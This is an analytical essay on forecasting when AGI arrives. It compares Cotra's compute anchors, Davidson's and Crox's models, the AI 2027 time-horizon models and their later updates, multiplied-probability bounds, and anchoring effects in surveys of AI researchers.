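Alexander's review of February 2026 uses slightly lower figures, 10.7-fold growth against an expected 3.6-fold. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 200% a year (threefold) instead of the expected 30%, and raw compute grew 3.6-fold instead of the 2.8-fold that his other numbers imply. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the underestimate.

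Davidson's 2023 model kept the idea of a compute requirement but let AI speed up research as it learned to do more of the work. Its main new quantity was the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of economic tasks and AI that can do all of them, which Davidson put at about 4 orders of magnitude. Alexander says the model moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. With Davidson's own settings, it gave about 2040.

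In 2025 John Crox recalculated Davidson's model using growth of about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in the original. Alexander, who drew on Crox's work, gives a measured rate of 10.7-fold and an expected rate of 3.6-fold. The measured rates are nearly the same, at 1.08 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, and Alexander's reflects companies' plans for the next few years. The expected rates probably differ because they describe different periods. Cotra's inputs give about 3.7-fold growth a year until 2025 and 2.4-fold afterwards, which would explain both expected rates if Davidson's inputs followed a similar path.

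Crox changed two things, and his intermediate results show the effect of each. Alexander reports that the model gives AGI in 2030 with updated numbers, which makes it sound as though growth alone explained the shift.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement, 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶ | 2032 |
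| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox lowered the requirement by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model puts 6 orders of magnitude between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so the assumed starting point largely determines the end point. The 2.5% was a judgement that Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. He then allowed for slower growth as budgets reached their limits, and got a mean date of 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

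### Anchors and growth rates

Most critics of Cotra's report attacked the anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the argument should not make anyone much more certain about dates. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the result depended on Moore's law continuing, and briefly mentioned what proved to be the largest error, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers.

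In the hand calculation, keeping only Cotra's middle anchor, as Alexander did, lowers the compute requirement by one OOM and moves the forecast date from 2053 to 2049. Changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress moves the date far more, as the next table shows with Cotra's other inputs held fixed.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Date in the hand calculation |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 2053 |
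| 1.7-fold (unadjusted image-classifier trend) | 2042 |
| 2-fold | 2040 |
| 3-fold (rate in the 2025 and 2026 reviews) | 2035 |
| 6-fold | 2031 |

Correcting this rate to threefold moves the date 18 years earlier, as much as lowering the requirement by more than 5 orders of magnitude would. Faster growth in raw compute moves it another few years earlier.

The requirement can still be important. Alexander's test had a small effect, which is unsurprising because it replaced Cotra's mixture with an anchor near the mixture's centre. Kokotajlo reported that he got a median of about 2030 by changing only one of Cotra's inputs, the requirement, to a value he found reasonable. In the hand calculation, that median takes a requirement of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 7 orders of magnitude below Cotra's and close to her own human-lifetime anchor. Crox's intermediate results also show a larger effect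 from the requirement than from growth.

A span of 20 orders of magnitude takes 50 years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth and 19 years at 10.7-fold. If the faster growth lasts, the same bound on the compute requirement supports a much narrower range of dates now than it seemed to in 2020.

Cotra's treatment of growth also made her range of dates too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that she used a wide distribution for the compute requirement but single values for growth rates. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. If she had used a distribution for algorithmic progress that included threefold growth, her model would have given those dates a much higher probability, and readers would have seen which input to argue about.

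### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers still disagree about the threefold rate, partly because they measure different things. Some measure catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match a score that another model has already reached. Estimates of catch-up progress from public models range from 16- to 60-fold a year.

Critics doubt the method because its results for separate score levels range from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. They also suspect that a few models with wasteful training, such as Grok 3, make later ones look efficient. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowered the average from about 58-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so those two models do not explain the result. It is harder to answer the objections that later models may have trained on material closer to the benchmark, and that reasoning models move computation from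 training to use, which this measure doesn't count. One critic still agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

The rate at the frontier matters more than the catch-up rate for forecasting when the first developer reaches a milestone, because that developer has no better model to copy. A catch-up rate would give dates that are too early. The range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is safer, but by the hand calculation it still leaves nine years between the earliest and latest dates.

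### Can anyone score a date for AGI yet?

Cotra's median can't yet be checked against events, because AI has not automated the whole economy or caused a second industrial revolution. Alexander calls it about twenty years too late because most forecasters now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but that only compares it with other forecasts. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will have been right and her reviewers wrong. Some sceptics go further and doubt that anyone can predict when scientists will make a discovery that nobody yet knows how to make.

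The inputs to these forecasts can already be checked. Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress was too low, regardless of when AGI arrives. But getting an input right is only weak evidence about how much compute AGI requires, and so is success at short-range forecasting. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. The half who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 did about as well as everyone else, so a year of results could not distinguish between the two views.

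The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecasters expected 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Their forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was far too low. They expected $16 billion, and revenue reached a yearly rate of $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many forecasters also underestimated a growth rate, as Cotra had. They extrapolated two- to threefold growth in revenue, which actually grew 4.8-fold.

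The forecast dates can be partly tested within a few years. Cotra's 2020 model gave about a 5% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2028 and 9% by 2031, while Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. Their milestones differ, but if neither has been reached by the start of the 2030s, Cotra's lower probabilities will look better than they do now.

### More recent dates

The AI Futures Project now bases its forecast dates on benchmark trends instead of comparisons with the brain. In December 2025, one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, gave a median date of mid-2032 for AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2027 and 2085. At the time, a combined forecast from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project's dates had moved slightly earlier.

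People who build AI tend to give earlier dates. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the earliest, around 2027 and 2028, come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg now separates minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which can also do exceptional work such as developing new scientific theories. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI arrives.

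## How does the choice of bound change the forecast date?

An upper bound on the compute that AI requires mostly affects the late end of a forecast. It moves the median by days or months unless it rules out much of what the forecaster thought likely. Changing the assumed growth rate can move the median by years. A model with invented inputs shows why, and several published forecasts show much the same pattern.

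### A worked model

Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the compute needed for AGI follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude (OOMs), centered on 10³² FLOP with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. Developers can already supply 10²⁷ FLOP, and effective compute grows 10.7-fold, or 1.03 OOMs, a year. At that rate, the median wait is 5 ÷ 1.03, or about 4.9 years. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies below the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, which here is 10³⁵·⁸ FLOP. The forecaster is therefore 90% sure that developers will have enough compute within 8.6 years.

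A cap removes the probability above it and scales the rest up to 100%. A cap at 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution, lies three standard deviations above the mean and removes about 0.13%. The new median is the old 49.93rd percentile, which is only 0.005 OOMs below the old median, so the median date moves about two days earlier.

A cap at 10³⁶ FLOP removes the top 9.1% of the probability distribution. The new median is the old 45.4th percentile, 10³¹·⁷ FLOP, which developers reach four months sooner than the old median. The new 90th percentile is the old 81.8th, 10³⁴·⁷ FLOP, which they reach 1.1 years sooner than the old 90th percentile, 10³⁵·⁸ FLOP.

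| Cap on the requirement | Probability deleted | Median wait at 1.03 OOMs a year | 90% wait at 1.03 OOMs a year | Median wait at 0.56 OOMs a year | 90% wait at 0.56 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.85 years | 8.59 years | 8.93 years | 15.79 years |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 0.13% | 4.85 years | 8.57 years | 8.92 years | 15.76 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 9.1% | 4.52 years | 7.50 years | 8.31 years | 13.79 years |
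| 10³⁴ FLOP | 25% | 3.92 years | 6.16 years | 7.20 years | 11.33 years |

At the faster growth rate, each 1% of probability that a loose cap removes makes the median date about two weeks earlier. A floor at 10²⁷ FLOP, which developers already have without having built AGI, removes 4.8% of the probability in this model and delays the median by about two months.

Slowing growth to 0.56 OOMs a year, the rate in earlier compute-based forecasts, delays the median by about four years. At the fast rate, moving the median four years earlier would require a cap near 10²⁹ FLOP, which would remove 84% of the probability. Few people who start with this bell curve would accept a cap that low.

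As with the even spread, a cap brings the forecast forward more when growth is slow. At 0.56 OOMs a year, the cap at 10³⁶ makes the median seven months earlier instead of four, and the 90% date two years earlier instead of 1.1.

The effect is larger still if growth slows partway. Suppose effective compute grows by 1.03 OOMs a year for five years, then by only 0.3 OOMs a year (one doubling). The median stays at 4.9 years because developers reach 10³² FLOP before the slowdown, but the 90% date moves out to 17.3 years. The cap at 10³⁶ FLOP brings the 90% date forward by 3.7 years and the median by only four months. If effective compute stopped growing at 10³⁴ FLOP, the forecaster would give a 25% chance that developers never have enough compute, and the cap would lower that to 18%.

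Forecasters who expect such a slowdown get long right tails. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expects growth in compute and staff to slow over time, which spreads the late part of its forecast over more years.

### Cotra's weights and limits

Cotra's 2020 model has a wider distribution than this, and its supply of compute almost stops growing. She combined her anchors by weighting each one, and reserved 10% of the probability for the case where transformative AI needs more compute than any of them implies.

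| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | | 10% | 100% |

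The running total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the mixture is close to that anchor's median. A reader who is certain that evolution is an upper bound can drop the last 10%. That makes the new median the old 45th percentile, which probably still falls near the medium-horizon anchor.

Cotra also limited the supply of compute. Besides capping spending on one run at 1% of GDP, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought a million times as much, around 2070, and that algorithms would stop improving after about 45 years. From then on, supply could grow only as fast as the economy. At 3% annual growth, another tenfold increase would take 78 years.

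These limits explain why the chance under the evolution anchor levels off. Under that anchor, Cotra's model reaches a 50% chance of affordable transformative AI only around 2090, and the chance is still about 50% in 2100 and afterwards. A rough calculation gives the reason:

- One per cent of US GDP was about $200 billion in 2020, and at 3% growth it would be about $2.1 trillion in 2100.
- GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. A millionfold improvement makes that 7 × 10²² FLOP per dollar, so the largest run would use about 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP.
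- Algorithms that improve 1.3-fold a year for 45 years gain a factor of about 130,000, which raises effective compute to about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

That is only a factor of five below the anchor's median of 10⁴¹. Because the distribution around the median is wide, the chance of having enough compute is around one half or slightly below, and it hardly changes while supply is nearly flat. During this period, an argument that lowers the requirement by one OOM moves the forecast date decades earlier. The same argument would move it less than three years earlier in the 2030s, when Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 2.4-fold a year.

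The limits are themselves soft bounds, and some have held up better than others. The limit on price still looks generous. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. At Ho and colleagues' central limit for 16-bit arithmetic on present-day chip technology, that is enough energy for only 10²² FLOP, a seventh of Cotra's limit, even if the chips were free. With 4-bit arithmetic, it is enough for about 1.7 × 10²³.

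The limit on algorithms looks too tight. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020 and continue to do so, they will reach the limit, a 130,000-fold improvement, by about 2031. This is an approximation, because Cotra set separate limits for each anchor, but a limit that she expected to matter in the 2060s may be tested within a few years.

Before he worked on the Direct Approach, Barnett objected, like Hobbhahn, that Cotra used single guesses for prices, algorithms and spending, so her final dates left out her uncertainty about them. He also doubted her guess for prices. One study had found that prices halved only every 3.5 years in the previous decade, and he gave about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. He had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and Cotra's report did not change his view much.

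In the worked model, this omission narrows the forecast range considerably. With growth fixed at 1.03 OOMs a year, the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 1.1 to 8.6 years. If the forecaster instead gives equal odds to growth of 1.03 and 0.56 OOMs a year, the range is 1.4 to 13.5 years, about 60% wider.

Karnofsky replied that Cotra had also run a conservative version of the forecast. In that version, the price of compute halved every 3.5 years and stopped falling after four orders of magnitude, and the median date was still 2100. Barnett answered that a median of exactly 2100 only barely supports the claim "this century". They also disagreed about whether slower hardware progress would speed up software progress. Karnofsky expected companies to put more effort into algorithms if chips disappointed them, while Barnett thought researchers would have less compute for testing new ideas.

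A commenter pointed out that adding uncertainty about growth thickens both the early and late tails, so Barnett's objection should also raise the chance of AGI by 2030. The inputs have since tended to favor earlier dates. Compute per dollar has improved at least as fast as Cotra assumed, and algorithms have improved much faster. Barnett was right that her dates were too precise, but the errors were mostly in the opposite direction from the one he expected.

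### A trend that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project's models use a required time horizon instead of a required amount of compute. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a future in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. One supporting model estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

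That model started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling, and another 40% or so to a faster path on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster path, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an endless series of doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist titotal showed that the horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever the AI's starting horizon and whatever horizon it has to reach, even if it starts at a nanosecond and has to reach a trillion years.

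The next table applies the formula to the two forecasters' thresholds and to a much lower starting point. It leaves out the model's other steps, such as the further speed-up from AI helping with AI research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon that counts as enough | Doublings | Time with steady doubling | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
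| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

With steady doubling, choosing a bound of 10 years instead of 1.5 months changes the forecast date by more than two years. On the faster path, that choice changes the date by about eight months, as does starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The median moved out to 2035, presumably because the steady-doubling simulations took far longer.

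The faster path thus has a latest date, which depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. Changing the reduction to 5% doubles the time from 45 months to 90. But the forecasters gave no uncertainty range for the 10%, and titotal found no strong evidence for it.

One of the forecasters' arguments for an accelerating trend was that a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill for a two-month one, while going from one day to two is a bigger step. titotal doubted this for people and even more for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has many tutorials for short jobs and few for year-long ones.

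Another argument was that the gap between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, because recent models appear on the chart sooner after completion than older ones did. A third argument was that horizons had recently grown faster, but titotal replied that a one-time gain from new training methods could also explain this.

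Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of these points and dropped the argument about release gaps, but they kept the accelerating curve. Lifland argued that going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought it better to guess at an important effect than to leave it out because nobody had measured it.

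*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a more general argument. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon will by definition be infinite, so the trend must reach infinity at some date. This may well be true, but it is as consistent with 2029 as with 2129. The argument rules out steady doubling forever, which few people would defend, but it doesn't determine how soon the curve bends, so the forecast date came from the 10% figure.

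### Three to five years later, and back again

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating path and in September 2028 with steady doubling. The new model gives December 2031, between three and five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference as follows.

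| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it can fully replace coders | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how fast time horizons grow | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | About 1 year |

Most of the delay came from correcting the model. The old version ignored diminishing returns, so AI that doubled research effort would double the speed of progress forever. It also contained a bug that exaggerated AI's help in the intermediate years. Lifland and Kokotajlo say these corrections changed their views more than new evidence did.

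The shape of the trend still mattered as much as all the corrections together. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating curve with steady doubling delayed the Automated Coder (an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff) by five years, to 2034. Steady doubling at the more recent pace of about every four months gave 2030. Kokotajlo also did not know what horizon to require, and asked whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.

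In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* again moved the forecasts earlier, shifting Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, and both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. At a steady four months per doubling, a threefold cut in the requirement moves the date up by only about six months. The rest of Kokotajlo's shift, about a year, comes from the faster trend and the strong results of newly tested models.

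By August the forecasters had concluded that an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added two other measures, coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI) and the leading AI company's revenue. In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was about 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028.

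Under this model, the date is less sensitive to the threshold than to the present level of uplift. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. The wait is 44 months if present uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

All three yardsticks gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favored their existing views. As a separate check, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would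 arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

The largest change came in November, from a measured rate of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice the historical rate, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. An observation that unlikely carries more than 4.6 bits of information, compared with 0.14 bits for the cap at 10³⁶ FLOP in the worked model.

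All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it as AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

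They reached these dates partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those futures was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This filtering treats the estimate as correct. Under the rule for soft bounds, a forecaster who is only half convinced by the estimate should move about half as much probability as the filter does.

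Others read the same evidence differently. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In 2020, her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

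In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli objects that METR's findings cover only AI research and don't show whether an AI that excels at it can quickly master other fields, where data may be hard to collect. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers more compute for experiments, and that this explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's own work does. Doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself speed up progress about 1.24-fold.

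The reported productivity gains also look too large to Tadepalli. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their compute to keep the latest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would accelerate overall progress by only 10 to 12%, though the true effect is probably somewhat higher.

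Measured task lengths are also far below those in the original scenario. Naam finds that the horizons in *AI 2027* at an 80% success rate are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 114 times as long as Google's.

### Ten conditions multiplied together

A forecaster can also bound the probability of a milestone directly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists ten things that must happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less (defined as under $25 an hour). Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

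| Condition, by 2043 | Probability, given the conditions above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
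| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

If every condition is necessary, the chance of AGI cannot exceed the chance that all ten hold. It also cannot exceed the chance that any one of them holds, so a reader who trusts only the 16% estimate still has an upper bound. The product is much lower than any one factor, but errors in the factors compound. If each factor were a fifth higher, the product would be about six times as high, or 2.5%. The geometric mean of the factors is 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%.

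A common mistake with such products is to multiply probabilities that do not take the earlier conditions into account. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast. If it is, each of five conditions has a 90% chance of holding, and if not, each has a 30% chance, independently of the others in both cases. Each condition then has an overall chance of 48%, and multiplying five of those gives 2.5%. The true chance that all five hold is 18%, seven times as high, because each condition that holds makes it more likely that progress is fast, which raises the chance of the rest. Once four have held, the fifth has an 88% chance.

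Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They write that they would have given substantially lower estimates for cheap chips and new factories if they had not assumed success at earlier steps. They also assigned higher probabilities to regulation and war in a world close to AGI, which lowers the product. Readers cannot easily check how large these adjustments were, and people tend to adjust too little when they imagine a world very different from their own.

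The other weakness is that AGI may be possible without meeting every condition. If the ten conditions describe only one route to AGI, multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of that route, which is a lower bound on the total probability of AGI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic questioned the first three conditions and was most sceptical of the estimate for running costs. The second condition is that AGIs learn faster than people. The critic argued that AI could run at ten times human speed and that thousands of copies could learn in parallel. By the critic's estimate, people learn to do research in about 20 years, so an AI that learned no better than a person could then become a researcher in about two years and help with the remaining problems.

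Sanders replied that the condition matters more the later AGI arrives, since an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn almost every job. He also doubted that copies would help much where learning requires real-world experience. Self-driving cars have learned more slowly than teenagers, partly because simulated roads leave out much of what happens on real ones. Under both arguments, this condition depends heavily on when the first condition is met, so a single 40% estimate has to cover many different cases.

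The 16% lowers the final product more than any other factor, and it depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI will need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need within four OOMs of that, and expect hardware to improve by no more than about two OOMs in 15 years. A reader who accepts Carlsmith's figure would give this condition a much higher probability, but even at 100% the final product would be only 2.5%. Dropping the condition about learning as well would raise it to 6.2%. The remaining eight factors average 71%, and they would have to average about 92% to give AGI by 2043 a 50% chance.

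## Do the numbers offered in a question shape the answers forecasters give?

Many published dates for AGI come from surveys or forecasting platforms, where the questions already contain numbers, such as a list of years, a set of probabilities or the endpoints of a scale. The question writer chooses these numbers, and they can shift the answers as much as a bound in a model does.

### Anchoring in psychology

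Forecasters choose the anchors in their models because they see some connection between those anchors and the unknown quantity. In psychology, anchoring instead means people's tendency to stay too close to whatever number they start from, even an irrelevant one.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then moved up or down from that number to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. It is also easy to reproduce in a classroom, where 20 participants are enough, according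 to the teaching guide *Anchoring effect*.

People also anchor on numbers they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result far too little. Compound growth in compute also involves repeated multiplication, so a forecaster who extrapolates it by intuition is likely to underestimate it.

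Anchoring can make estimates for a chain of conditions too high or too low. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, which has a 48% chance, than on a single 50% draw, because their estimates stay too close to 90%. Someone who judges AGI by 2043 as a whole may therefore overestimate its probability if it depends on many steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, avoids that error but gives too low a result if people adjust each step's probability upward too little.

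The effect can also influence a compute model when a forecaster adjusts an anchor by judgement, as Cotra did with the human-lifetime figure. Tversky and Kahneman's results give reason to suspect that these adjustments are too small, but don't show by how much.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers can ask forecasters for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year. Both questions concern the same probability distribution, so a consistent person would give matching answers.

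Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. Another group saw the median of those values and gave the odds that the true figure was above or below it. If the two groups had agreed, the second group would have said 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1.

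Neither group was well calibrated. Events to which the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. If outcomes fall beyond each end of a range that often, a range meant to contain 80% of outcomes contains only about 52%. The second group was too cautious, giving an average chance of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. The average of 10% and 34% is 22%, close to how often the events happened, which gives a little support to combining the two kinds of question.

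In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined answers to two forms of question. In October 2023 they surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. They randomly assigned each respondent one form of question throughout. Half gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and half gave the probability that it would be feasible by each of three future dates set in the survey.

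Respondents who were asked to name years gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2040. Those who were asked for probabilities at fixed dates put the 50% point in 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, so the form of the question probably caused the 17-year gap. The headline date of 2047 weights the two groups equally, and a different weighting would have given a different date. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, found the same kind of effect in all its prediction questions.

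Tversky and Kahneman's experiment explains only part of this. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 40. If asking about fixed dates reduces odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 3 to 1, the answers become 25%, 50% and 75%. The forecast is more spread out, but its median is still 20 years away, so something else must have moved the researchers' median later.

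One possible influence is the list of dates, since respondents may have taken the 10, 20 and 40 years offered for this milestone as a hint about which answers were sensible. Most questions in the survey series ended at 50 years, but an early survey used 40 here by mistake and the later ones kept it for consistency. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of AI researchers, offered 1, 5 and 10 years. Comparing the surveys cannot isolate the effect of the dates, because the 2022 questions asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", while Grace and colleagues asked when it would be feasible. A cleaner test would offer different lists of years for the same milestone.

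### When the gap comes from meaning

The surveys also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents consistently gave a much later date for this than for every task.

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
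| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The numbers offered in the questions cannot explain much of the gap, since both questions used the same probabilities and nearly the same years. Respondents must have understood the questions differently or been influenced by the order of the survey.

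Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking of a hard case may have pushed their answers later, which would be a form of anchoring that needs no number in the question. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations.

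Others may have answered about adoption, although the question said "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey can't separate these explanations, so the 69 years do not measure how long adoption will take.

### Probability beyond the last number

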